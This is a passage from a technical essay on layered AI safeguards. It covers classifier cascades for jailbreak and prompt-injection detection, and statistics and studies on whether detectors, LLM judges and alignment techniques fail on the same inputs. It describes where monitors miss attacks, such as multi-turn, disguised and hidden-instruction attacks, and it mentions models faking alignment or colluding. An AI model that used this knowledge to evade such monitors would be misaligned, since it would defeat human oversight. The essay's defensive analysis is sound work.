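| *False alarms* | | |
| Ordinary short requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| *Misses* | | |
| Short attack requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks that another model has disguised | 42.5% | 20.7% |

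The probe is better at some tasks and Flash at others, which may explain why the cascade seemed to do better than either alone. But the probe misses about twice as many multi-turn attacks as Flash, and of these the cascade can catch only the ones that the probe escalates.

The saving is large, but its exact size is unclear. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade that beats Flash costs about a fiftieth as much. They also report that error is lowest when 8% of requests go to Flash, which would cost about a twelfth as much as Flash alone if all requests were equally long. Presumably the fiftieth is for a different setting, or the escalated requests were shorter. An appendix gives the share for the lowest-error setting as about 3%, not 8%.

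### When an extra phase makes things worse

A company that rents a model from someone else usually can't use a probe. Majhi and colleagues built GuardChain for cheap processors instead, and their estimated cloud prices show how much the choice of first classifier matters:

| Classifier | Cost per million prompts | F1 on familiar attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine on word frequencies | $0.17 | 0.964 |
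| LightGBM, a set of decision trees | $2.77 | 0.968 |
| Small neural network (Mamba, 130 million parameters) | $6.80 | 0.960 |
| Fine-tuned language model (Gemma, 2 billion parameters) | $13.54 | 0.974 |

In GuardChain, LightGBM runs between the pattern check and the neural network. On the unfamiliar attacks, most of which it missed, LightGBM escalated 20.3% of prompts to the network. Majhi and colleagues put the cost at $3.58 per million prompts and calculate that running the network on every prompt would cost 1.9 times as much. But they count only the cost of the phase that settles each prompt. With LightGBM's cost included for every prompt, the total is $2.77 + 0.203 × $6.80 = $4.15 per million, and running the network on every prompt would cost 1.6 times as much.

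LightGBM accounts for two thirds of that cost, and the small classifier likewise accounted for most of the cost of Anthropic's first cascade. The support vector machine is almost as accurate as LightGBM on familiar attacks. If it replaced LightGBM and escalated the same share of prompts, the pipeline would cost about $1.55.

On familiar attacks, the whole pipeline reached an F1 of 0.911, lower than that of every classifier in the table. That corresponds to roughly 600 errors in a test of 5,924 prompts, compared with about 200 for LightGBM alone. The pattern check probably caused the drop. It settled 18% of the prompts before they reached LightGBM, and adding it in front of LightGBM without the third phase lowered F1 to 0.909. When Majhi and colleagues altered the spelling of the same prompts, the pattern check settled only about 5% of them, and the pipeline's F1 was within 0.01 of LightGBM's.

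The altered spelling also reversed the classifiers' ranking. LightGBM reached an F1 of 0.948 and the fine-tuned Gemma only 0.687, although Gemma costs five times as much. Escalating these prompts from LightGBM to Gemma would have sent them to a worse detector.

Widening the band of scores that GuardChain escalates therefore helps only if the next detector is better on those inputs. It was better on unfamiliar attacks. With a margin of 0.15 on each side, the network caught 397 attacks that the first two phases would have cleared.

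### Asking about the topic first

The first phase can check for something different from the last. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the systems OpenAI described in 2025 for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 begin with a fast classifier that checks for sensitive subjects. In the GPT-5 system, it checks whether the content is related to biology. Only content on a sensitive subject goes on to a classifier that uses more compute. Anthropic's first phase, by contrast, already checks for attempts to get around the safeguards.

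A topic is probably easier to recognize than an intention, so a small classifier that looks only for the topic may miss less. It would send both a student's and an attacker's question about the same organism to the second classifier, without having to tell them apart. But the second classifier would also have to run on every harmless conversation about biology, which makes the design less attractive for a subject as common as programming. An attacker who can disguise the topic would also avoid the second classifier.

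### When the judge alone does better

*CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter security model that can answer the same question in two ways. In its fast mode, a small added component computes a probability from the model's internal state without generating any text. In its slow mode, the model writes out a verdict, like an LLM judge. A cascade uses the fast mode first and sends uncertain cases to the slow one.

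One test measured how well each mode detects harmful requests among 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless ones from WildJailbreak, a public collection:

| Method | Recall | False-alarm rate | Share of requests that need generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast mode, threshold 0.3 | 88.9% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Cascade | 94.4% | 14.8% | 34% |
| Slow mode alone | 96.6% | 14.3% | 100% |

An earlier run used 300 of the harmful requests and the same number of harmless ones as the full test. The slow mode reached 96.7% in that run, so the smaller sample doesn't explain its lead. The cascade and the slow mode differ by only one false alarm. The cascade therefore avoids two thirds of the generation but loses about two points of recall, with no gain in accuracy.

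The cascade's thresholds explain most of its errors. It escalates scores between 0.3 and 0.7 for a second opinion, but outside that band it blocks anything above 0.2, so a request that scores 0.25 is blocked without one. At a threshold of 0.2, the fast mode alone has a recall of 95.5% and a false-alarm rate of 16.2%. About 20 of the cascade's 31 false alarms must therefore be harmless requests that score between 0.2 and 0.3, and 90 of its 112 misses are harmful requests that score below 0.2.

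Extending the band down to 0.2 would give those 20 harmless requests a second check and would raise the share of requests that need generated text from 34% to about 41%. It wouldn't catch any of the 90 harmful requests that the fast mode clears.

On other tasks, the cascade's accuracy depended heavily on the second detector. Mayoral-Vilches tested how well both modes could detect whether the model had refused a request, using 600 of its answers. The fast mode was right 96.5% of the time and the slow mode 76.5%. The cascade was right 82.3% of the time, because it sent the fast mode's uncertain cases to the less accurate slow mode. The two modes were closer when reviewing source code for vulnerabilities. There, the cascade reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on vulnerable code and on safe code) of 90.2%, compared with 84.1% for the fast mode and 88.8% for the slow one.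 The gain over the slow mode amounts to only a few of the 251 test cases.

A threshold that works for one task can fail on another. When the fast mode screened documents for hidden instructions to an agent, its AUC was an almost perfect 0.998. But with the threshold set at 0.5 before the test, it caught only 21 of 165 attacks. A threshold of 0.2 would have caught 88, still with no false alarms on the 70 harmless documents, but Mayoral-Vilches tried that value only after seeing the results.

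False alarms do more harm when the classifier guards an agent, because blocking one step can end the whole task. In a simulation with 64 attacked tasks and 32 ordinary ones, attackers succeeded 16 times against the unguarded agent, which completed 23 of the ordinary tasks. With the fast mode as a guard, attackers succeeded 4 times, but the agent completed only 13 ordinary tasks. With the slow mode, attackers succeeded twice and the agent completed 22 ordinary tasks. The fast mode uses less computation, but in this test it was worse than the slow mode for both security and usefulness. All of these tests come from the model's developer, Alias Robotics, and used attacks that were fixed in advance.

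## What does it mean for detectors to fail independently?

Anthropic's probe and its large classifier work well together, probably because they make different mistakes. Multiplying miss rates, which gave the estimate of one missed package in 4,000 for the invented registry, requires something more exact. For two detectors, the multiplication is correct only if, among threats alone,

P(both miss) = P(1 misses) × P(2 misses)

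Equivalently, when one detector misses a threat, the other's chance of missing it doesn't change. The pattern check misses 50 of the 1,000 malicious packages. If the two detectors are independent, the classifier misses 5 of those 50, the same 10% it misses among the other 950. With more detectors, the rate at which they all miss the same threat has to equal the product of their individual miss rates.

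### Agreement over all inputs is a different matter

Any two useful detectors agree more often than chance on a mixture of threats and harmless inputs, because both tend to flag the threats. Correlation measures this agreement. It is 0 if one verdict doesn't help predict the other, and 1 if the two verdicts always match.

Even if the errors of the pattern check and the classifier are independent, their verdicts have a correlation of 0.14 over all 100,000 packages in the registry. On a test set with equal numbers of malicious and harmless packages, the correlation would be 0.75. Neither correlation shows whether the detectors miss the same threats, so a tester has to compare their verdicts on threats alone, and then on harmless inputs alone to see whether their false alarms overlap. Either kind of overlap can make naive Bayes double-count evidence.

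### Separate origins don't guarantee independence

*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) criticizes software engineers for using "independent" loosely to describe teams that worked apart, the programs those teams wrote, and the way the programs failed. Teams that work apart can still write programs that fail together.

Detectors can fail together when they share training data. For example, two vendors may train on the same public list of malicious packages. Eslamimehr (2026) warns in *SAGE*, a proposed safety architecture for generative AI, that layers also fail together if they share base models, policy categories or infrastructure.

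Detectors trained on separate data may still fail together. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) describes a stack whose members share almost no training data but are all built around the same language model. A prompt that pushes the model away from its usual safe behaviour could therefore mislead both a probe on its activations and a filter based on its word probabilities. Alotaibi and Ahmed treat this as a possibility to test, since other causes could also make the safeguards fail together.

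*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives an example that assumes a model refuses 60% of direct prompt injections, an input classifier stops 70%, and an output filter stops 50%. If the three fail independently, they all miss 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%, of the injections. The same work gives an example of how this calculation can fail, in which the input classifier can't read Telugu in Latin script and the output filter may not be able to read it either.

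Suppose one attack in five is in a language that neither filter can read, and the filters' overall miss rates stay at 30% and 50%. Then 9.5% of attacks get through instead of 6%, even if everything else is independent.

### The exact formula for two detectors

The joint miss rate of two detectors depends only on their separate miss rates, p₁ and p₂, and the correlation ρ between their misses:

joint = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

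Eslamimehr applies this formula to AI safeguards, as do Alotaibi and Ahmed. It rearranges the definition of correlation, which is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. If a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, the covariance of two detectors' results is joint − p₁p₂, and each result has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)).

For the pattern check and the classifier, the formula gives these results:

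| Correlation between misses | Malicious packages both miss, of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| −0.08 | 0 |
| 0 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 25 |
| 0.69 | 50 |

The correlation here can't exceed 0.69, which it reaches when the classifier misses all 50 packages that the pattern check misses. A correlation of 1 is possible only when the two miss rates are equal. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore warn against comparing raw correlations between pairs of detectors with different miss rates.

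A small correlation matters more for good detectors than for poor ones. If two detectors each miss 10% of threats and their misses have a correlation of 0.1, then 1.9% of threats get past both, about twice the 1% expected under independence. If they each miss 1%, the same correlation raises the share that gets past both from 0.01% to 0.11%, an elevenfold increase.

The formula assumes that both detectors read the same input. Some safeguards rewrite a prompt or add text to it before the next one runs, and the formula then no longer describes the stack.

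### What holds without any assumption

A designer who knows only the separate miss rates can still put limits on the joint rate:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ joint ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

The upper limit holds because two detectors can't both miss more threats than the better one misses alone. The lower limit is above zero only when the miss rates add up to more than 100%, because some misses must then overlap. In the test by Gao and colleagues, for example, Cisco's static stage missed 40 of 60 malicious skills and SkillSpector's missed 28. The two stages must therefore have missed between 8 and 28 of the same skills. If they failed independently, we would expect them to share about 19 misses.

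For the registry's three detectors, the limits are 0 and 50 packages per 1,000. The independence estimate of 0.25 is close to the favourable limit, 0.

Measuring how often each pair of detectors misses the same threat narrows this range but may not give an exact figure. Suppose three detectors each miss 10% of threats and every pair jointly misses exactly 1%, as independence requires. All three together could still miss anywhere between 0% and 1% of threats, and that upper limit is ten times the 0.1% found by multiplying their individual miss rates.

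### Why separately built detectors fail together

Some threats are harder to detect than others, and this alone makes separately built detectors miss the same ones. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) proved the equivalent result for computer programs. It studied a plan to make critical software, such as flight control, more reliable by having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote on each output.

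To apply their argument to detectors, imagine all the detectors that different teams might build for the same job. Let θ(x), the difficulty of threat x, be the share of these detectors that miss x. Two teams that work separately are like two random draws from this collection, so both their detectors miss x with probability θ(x)². The joint miss rate over all threats is the average of this square:

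joint = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E is the average over threats and Var is the variance, which measures how much difficulty varies between threats. The product of the two miss rates is (E[θ])², so the joint miss rate exceeds that product by the variance of difficulty. The excess is zero only if all threats are equally hard.

Suppose each detector has a 2% chance of missing any given threat among 90% of threats, and an 82% chance among the other 10%. Each detector then misses 10% of threats overall.

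| Detectors | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate with this mix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.4% |

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain the result by what a miss reveals about a threat's difficulty. If the difficulty is already known, one detector's miss doesn't help predict whether the other will miss too, but if it is unknown, the miss is evidence that the threat is hard. In this example, a miss raises the probability that the threat belongs to the hard tenth from 10% to 82%, and a second detector then misses it with a probability of 68%.

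Majority voting does even worse here. With three detectors, the majority misses 9.3% of threats, hardly better than one detector. With five, it misses 9.6%, because most detectors miss each hard threat and a larger vote is more likely to go the same way. Eckhardt and Lee found the same effect in a hypothetical example where reliability peaked at seven versions and fell as more were added.

They also calculated how many more versions a designer could need than the independence assumption suggests. In one example, a single program fails on average on 2 inputs in 10,000, and the target for the voting system is less than one failure in a billion. Five versions would be enough if failures were independent, but the system needs 17 when difficulty varies as they assumed. They had little data on how difficulty varies in practice, so these figures are illustrations.

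The result describes the average over many possible pairs of detectors, but a particular pair could miss entirely different threats, and so miss the same threat less often than independent detectors would. As Littlewood and colleagues note, the model can't predict the reliability of a given system, because estimating θ(x) would take many separately built versions. A designer with two detectors has to measure their joint misses directly.

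Difficulty can also change as teams improve their products. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in debugging, which makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. The same could happen if several vendors fix their detectors' misses on the same public collection of threats. Each detector would improve, but its remaining misses would mostly be threats that the collection lacks.

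### Detectors that find different threats hard

Eckhardt and Lee's detectors all come from one collection, so they share one measure of difficulty. Littlewood and Miller removed this restriction in 1989, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. In their version, teams use different methods, A and B, and each method has its own difficulty function. The joint rate becomes

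joint = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if threats that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, in which case both detectors miss the same threat less often than they would if they failed independently.

Suppose half of all threats are in code and half are in prose. Method A misses 2% of the code threats and 18% of the prose threats, and method B does the reverse, so each misses 10% overall. If misses are independent within each type of threat, 1.6% of threats get past both detectors when both use method A. When one detector uses each method, 0.36% get past both, about a third of the 1% expected if misses were independent across all threats.

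Mixing methods is a reasonable choice even when their difficulty functions are similar. Since (θ_A − θ_B)² can't be negative, a mixed pair never has a higher joint miss rate than the average of an A–A pair and a B–B pair. It can still have a higher joint miss rate than the better of those two pairs, for instance if method B is much weaker.

Different designs alone don't ensure that two detectors fail together less often than independent ones would. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies the model to AI systems that write software and AI systems that check it, and shows that the covariance can't be negative if one underlying kind of difficulty makes both systems more likely to fail. For example, a heavily disguised payload may be harder for both a pattern check and an LLM judge to catch, even though they work in very different ways.

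The paper also proposes testing a checker by dividing its miss rate on the builder's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws from elsewhere. A ratio above 1 means the checker misses a larger share of the builder's flaws than of other flaws.

### Common causes and the beta factor

Reliability engineers often summarize shared failures in one number, the beta factor. Littlewood defines it as the probability that, if one component has failed, the others have failed too because of a common cause. For n detectors that each miss a share p of threats, a simple version of the model is

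joint ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The first term covers misses from the common cause, and the second covers misses that happen to coincide. If p is 10% and β is 0.1, two detectors jointly miss 1.8% of threats, three miss 1.07% and four miss 1.01%. Adding detectors can't bring the joint miss rate below βp, which is 1% here.

For hardware, Littlewood cites a 1981 study in which Bourne, Edwards and colleagues claim to have some data supporting values of β between 0.07 and 0.4. With detectors that each miss 10%, those values would put the floor between 0.7% and 4%. The study's example is a system that works as long as two of its three components do. The chance of system failure stays below one in 1,000 if each component fails no more than 1.8% of the time, assuming the failures are independent. Allowing for common causes lowers that limit to about 0.5%.

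Littlewood doubts that β stays the same as components improve. Suppose a team halves a detector's miss rate from 10% to 5% by fixing faults that only this detector has. If the common cause still makes it miss 1% of threats, β rises from 0.1 to 0.2, and the stack's miss rate still can't fall below 1%.

Eslamimehr gives a more cautious version of the floor. Let γ be the largest probability of an event that could disable every detector at once, such as a failure in shared infrastructure. If the detectors are otherwise independent, then

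joint ≤ γ + (1 − γ)p₁p₂…pₙ

With γ at 1%, the registry's limit is about 10 missed packages per 1,000, compared with 0.25 under full independence. The true number may be lower, because some detectors may still work during the event. But a designer who knows only γ and the miss rates can't guarantee a joint miss rate below γ, no matter how many detectors the stack has. Reducing γ would require detectors with less in common.

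### Overlap hurts under one rule and helps under the other

Overlapping misses are bad for a stack that follows the any-fires rule but good for one that follows all-must-fire.

Out of 1,000 malicious packages, the pattern check misses 50 and the classifier misses 100. Any-fires lets through the packages that both miss, and all-must-fire lets through those that at least one misses. With two detectors, these totals always add up to 150, because each additional package that both miss adds one to the first total and takes one from the second. The totals are 5 and 145 if the detectors miss packages independently, and 50 and 100 if the classifier also misses every package that the pattern check misses.

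False alarms work the other way round. When they overlap, any-fires stops fewer harmless packages and all-must-fire stops more. With all three detectors, the registry's results are:

| Rule | Errors | Malicious packages let through, of 1,000 | Harmless packages stopped, of 99,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any fires | Independent | 0.25 | 12,555 |
| Any fires | Overlap completely | 50 | 9,900 |
| All must fire | Independent | 188 | 2 |
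| All must fire | Overlap completely | 100 | 990 |

Under all-must-fire, two detectors that each catch 90% of threats have a combined recall of 81% if they fail independently and 90% if they miss exactly the same threats. Varying difficulty also raises recall. In the example where a tenth of the threats are hard, both detectors flag 86.8% of all threats, and the gain over 81% again equals the variance of difficulty.

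A detector can therefore be a good first phase and a poor second opinion. For example, a small classifier trained to imitate the LLM judge may miss mostly the same threats as the judge. In that case, using it to clear packages before the judge sees them loses little recall, because the judge would have missed most of those threats anyway. Running it beside the judge under any-fires would catch few extra threats. Any false alarms it shares with the judge are a drawback in the first phase, because it would escalate many of the harmless packages that the judge wrongly blocks.

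### Do AI safety techniques share their failure conditions?

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) apply this reasoning to alignment techniques, which are methods for preventing AI systems from causing harm. Suppose ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing, and a catastrophe requires all ten to fail. The probability of catastrophe is one in 10 billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if the techniques always fail together. The value of layered safety therefore depends on whether the techniques fail under the same conditions.

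Dung and Mai compare seven techniques against seven such conditions. Three of the techniques fit easily into current practice: training on human ratings, training on an AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three share five weaknesses. They may fail if:

- AI capabilities advance very far or in sudden jumps;
- models learn early in training to fake good behaviour;
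- training on a narrow harmful task makes a model misbehave broadly;
- judging an answer is about as hard as producing it;
- good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

Other combinations look better, such as debate and representation engineering, which share only the last weakness on the list according to Dung and Mai's table. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering changes the internal activations linked to concepts such as honesty.

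They conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails under different conditions, even if it fails more often. Suppose an existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. If a new one fails 5% of the time, but only when the existing one also fails, both fail 5% of the time. If the new one instead fails 20% of the time, independently of the existing one, both fail only 2% of the time.

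The evidence that current techniques fail together is much weaker. Dung and Mai count a condition as a failure mode if a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under it, so two techniques can share a failure mode without usually failing together. Suppose a condition holds in 10% of cases, and three techniques can fail only under that condition, where they fail independently of one another. If each fails 30% of the time under the condition, a single technique fails in 3% of all cases and all three fail together in 0.27%. If each fails 90% of the time, the figures are 9% and 7.3%. Both scenarios would look the same in a table of shared failure modes, but layering works far better in the first.

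Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a second layer helps whenever it stops something the first one lets through. Correlated failures reduce this benefit, but they remove it entirely only if the second layer misses everything the first one misses. Even in the example with the hard tenth, a second detector removed about a third of the misses.

Dung and Mai's selection of techniques also matters. They consider only methods that shape a system through its training or design, or by adjusting its activations. They leave out monitoring and safety evaluations, which they call promising parts of a layered defence. Their ratings are judgements, as they acknowledge, and some are inconsistent. In iterated amplification, for example, a person divides hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems. Dung and Mai mark this technique in their table as safe from deception and from collusion between AI systems,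 but write in the text that it may be prone to both.

A registry could settle some of these doubts about detectors by counting joint misses over thousands of packages. Measurement is harder for a condition such as early deception, which may be present in nearly all advanced AI systems or in almost none. If it is absent today, techniques that all depend on its absence could pass every test and still fail together once it appears.

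## Do real detectors fail on different inputs?

The best-known test of whether separately built systems fail on different inputs used ordinary programs instead of detectors. All the measurements in this section use test cases fixed in advance, so no attacker adapts to the system.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Eckhardt and Lee's model of varying difficulty concerned the engineering practice of using separately written programs for the same task. Airbus, for example, used two such programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310 aircraft. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption behind this practice, that separately written programs will fail independently.

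For an experiment by Knight and Leveson, students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of an anti-missile program from one specification. The program reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Every version got a different set of tests, because a common set would have filtered the same faults out of all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the versions on one million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests.

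Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own rate, two or more would be expected to fail on the same input about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, about ten times as often. On 704 of those inputs three or more programs failed, which would be expected less than once in the whole experiment.

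About half of the faults involved two or more programs. One task was to check whether three radar points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by checking whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180. That mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37 of those same inputs. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so a shared classroom doesn't explain the overlap.

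Voting still helped. Groups of three programs that decided by majority failed on average on about 40 inputs in a million, roughly 17 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on only about one input in a million.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, an advocate of the method, and several of his former students blamed the way Knight and Leveson had organized the programming. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own study of six programs, in which they removed 82 faults before accepting the programs and found only one identical pair among them.

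In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, so a count of identical faults doesn't test independence. They found no sign that the UCLA group had tested independence. They also argued that the 64-page UCLA specification fixed so much of the design that the programmers had little room to differ.

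A later NASA experiment is more persuasive than Knight and Leveson's reply, because they were defending their own work. Eckhardt and colleagues report it in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which covers 20 programs from four universities. According to Knight and Leveson, the experiment led to the same conclusion as theirs, and John Kelly, one of their critics, took part in it. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) also concluded that minor changes in how teams develop software would do little to prevent faults that make programs fail together.

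None of this shows that every set of programs fails together. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they tested, and their programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires. Detectors are easier to test because they fail much more often. A detector that misses 5% of threats misses 50 in a test with 1,000, which is enough to see whether another detector misses many of the same ones.

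Programs written by language models also fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Five coding agents, running on 23 models, wrote 48 programs from the original specification. Many of their common failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131.

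*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also reports results from *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), in which Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than if they failed independently, and a majority vote of five improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have with independent failures. The improvement depended much more on the choice of models than on the programming language or prompt wording. Both studies are preprints.

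### Language models choose the same wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how language models answered thousands of multiple-choice questions. They used two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

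On the leaderboard with 71 models, the average agreement was 60%. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed 33% of the time. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average agreement was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest.

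Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. A designer who replaces two detectors with better models from two different companies may therefore get fewer misses from each detector, but more overlap between their misses.

Two detectors that can only answer "harmful" or "harmless" always give the same wrong answer when they both miss a threat. A designer therefore needs to know how often both miss it, which these percentages don't measure. Kim and colleagues deliberately left that out so that accuracy wouldn't affect their measure.

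Their second experiment, which is closer to what an LLM judge does, used one model's answers to grade the others. The grading model marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. An LLM judge that checks an agent built on a similar model could overlook the agent's mistakes for the same reason.

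### Nine judges, about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how often judges are wrong together. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether one followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators chose. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one.

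Kohli summarized the overlap with a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With nine judges and a measured φ of 0.391, the result is 9/4.13, or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise the result above 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

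The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar data sets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. However, Kohli identified the best judge from the same test results, and it was not the same model on every data set, so an operator who has to choose a judge beforehand may do worse. On the first data set, the average judge was right about 67.5% of the time, about 4.5 points less than the panel.

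When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate but independent judges would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

These results may overstate how often the judges made real mistakes together. Human annotators were closely divided on some of the sentence pairs, and a model that gave the minority answer was marked wrong even if that answer was defensible. It is usually clearer whether an agent's command deletes a database. But Kohli found that sorting the pairs by how much the humans disagreed explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall compared with independent voting, so ambiguity doesn't seem to be the main cause.

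### Rules and judges on the same agent actions

Neither set of models was screening for threats. For security detectors, the question is how many of the threats missed by the first detector a second one catches. *Diversity for Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) and *Does Malware Detection Improve with Diverse AntiVirus Products?* (Gashi, Sobesto and colleagues, 2013) study the gain from combining antivirus engines. Yang (2026) cites both studies in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* and asks the same question about detectors that check an AI agent's actions before they run.

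Yang tested five detectors on 1,119 labelled actions, such as shell commands. 560 of the actions should be blocked, 379 are harmless, and 180 deserve only a warning. One detector is a set of 174 pattern rules. The other four are LLM judges that use OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Each detector's verdict is allow, warn, review (ask a person) or block.

A warning lets the action run, so Yang counts it as a miss when the action should be blocked. Whether "review" is a miss depends on whether anyone is there to review the action, so Yang reports every result twice, counting "review" as a catch in the lenient count and as a miss in the strict count.

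To express the overlap as one number, Yang asks how many independent detectors would have produced the joint miss rate:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the detectors' separate miss rates, which for two detectors is the square root of the product of their rates. Two detectors that fail independently score 2.

In the lenient count, Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 threats, or 10.5%. If they failed independently, both would miss the same threat about six times. They both missed 29, or 5.2%. Because their miss rates are equal, g is simply 0.105, and the score is

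ln(0.0518) / ln(0.1054) = −2.96 / −2.25 = 1.32

On this scale, the second judge therefore adds about a third as much as an independent one would. The pattern rules missed 75 threats, more than either judge, but Haiku missed only nine of those, and the rules and Haiku score 1.94 as a pair.

When two detectors have different miss rates, the lowest possible score is above 1, because the weaker detector raises g. In one of Yang's comparisons, the minimum was 1.73, so even a score of 1.8 would have been weak evidence of independence. For the pairs of rules and judges in the table below, the minimum is between 1.01 and 1.09. The table uses the strict count:

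| Detectors | Threats that all of them missed, of 560 | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 27 to 53 | 1.22 to 1.44 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 |
| Rules and one judge | 7 to 14 | 1.86 to 2.09 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 2.77 |

The rules combined with any single judge missed fewer threats than all four judges together. The last row depends on only two threats, so its score is very uncertain.

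If the same scores held in the invented registry, two LLM judges that each miss 5% of malicious packages would both miss about 20 of every 1,000 malicious packages, which amounts to 1.3 equivalent layers. The pattern check and one judge would both miss about 3 in 1,000, or 1.9 equivalent layers. If misses were independent, the figure for either pair would be 2.5 in 1,000.

Pairs of judges from different companies did little better than pairs from the same one. Pairs of Claude judges scored 1.22 to 1.32, and GPT-5.5 paired with a Claude judge scored 1.34 to 1.44. But Yang collected GPT-5.5's verdicts earlier, in larger batches and without recording the model version, which may explain the difference. The records were better for a judge from a third company, DeepSeek. On the 431 threats it read, it scored 1.26 to 1.34 when paired with the other judges and 1.83 when paired with the rules.

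Yang could not establish why the judges miss the same threats. Differences in difficulty among the threats explained 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and counted "review". Disguised commands don't seem to be the cause, since they got past two judges at once less often than plain commands of similar difficulty.

### A more accurate detector can add less

In the strict count, the rules caught 28 of the 32 threats that all three Claude judges missed, and GPT-5.5 caught 13. Someone choosing a fourth detector by accuracy would still prefer GPT-5.5, because it missed 9.8% of all the threats and the rules missed 13.9%.

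Yang also added a pack of rules for cloud services, which lowered the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the pack caught no threat that any group of three judges had missed. It also lowered the equivalent-layers score of the rules paired with a judge on the cloud actions, because the rules now missed fewer threats while the number that both missed stayed the same.

This result shows that a detector can get better without making the stack any safer. But it comes from one rule pack that affected fewer than 20 threats, so other improvements to the rules might well help.

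Using a different method isn't enough either. A simple blocklist of 50 patterns missed 86% of the threats. Yang added it to each of the four possible groups of three judges and counted the extra catches. The total was 9 for the blocklist, compared with 86 for the full rules and 22 for a fourth judge. (A threat counts more than once if several groups miss it.)

The full rules had the same weakness on unfamiliar kinds of threats. They missed 46 of the 87 threats involving cloud services, identity systems and software build pipelines (52.9%), compared with about 6% of the other threats. Even if two detectors fail independently, one that misses 53% of threats will also miss about half of the threats the other misses.

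The 6% is itself too favorable, because the rules' developers had tuned them on one of the other two test sets and added rules when cases in the second exposed gaps. This doesn't seem to explain the low overlap with the judges, though, because the scores hardly changed when Yang used an earlier version of the rules on that second set.

### When a judge asks for a review

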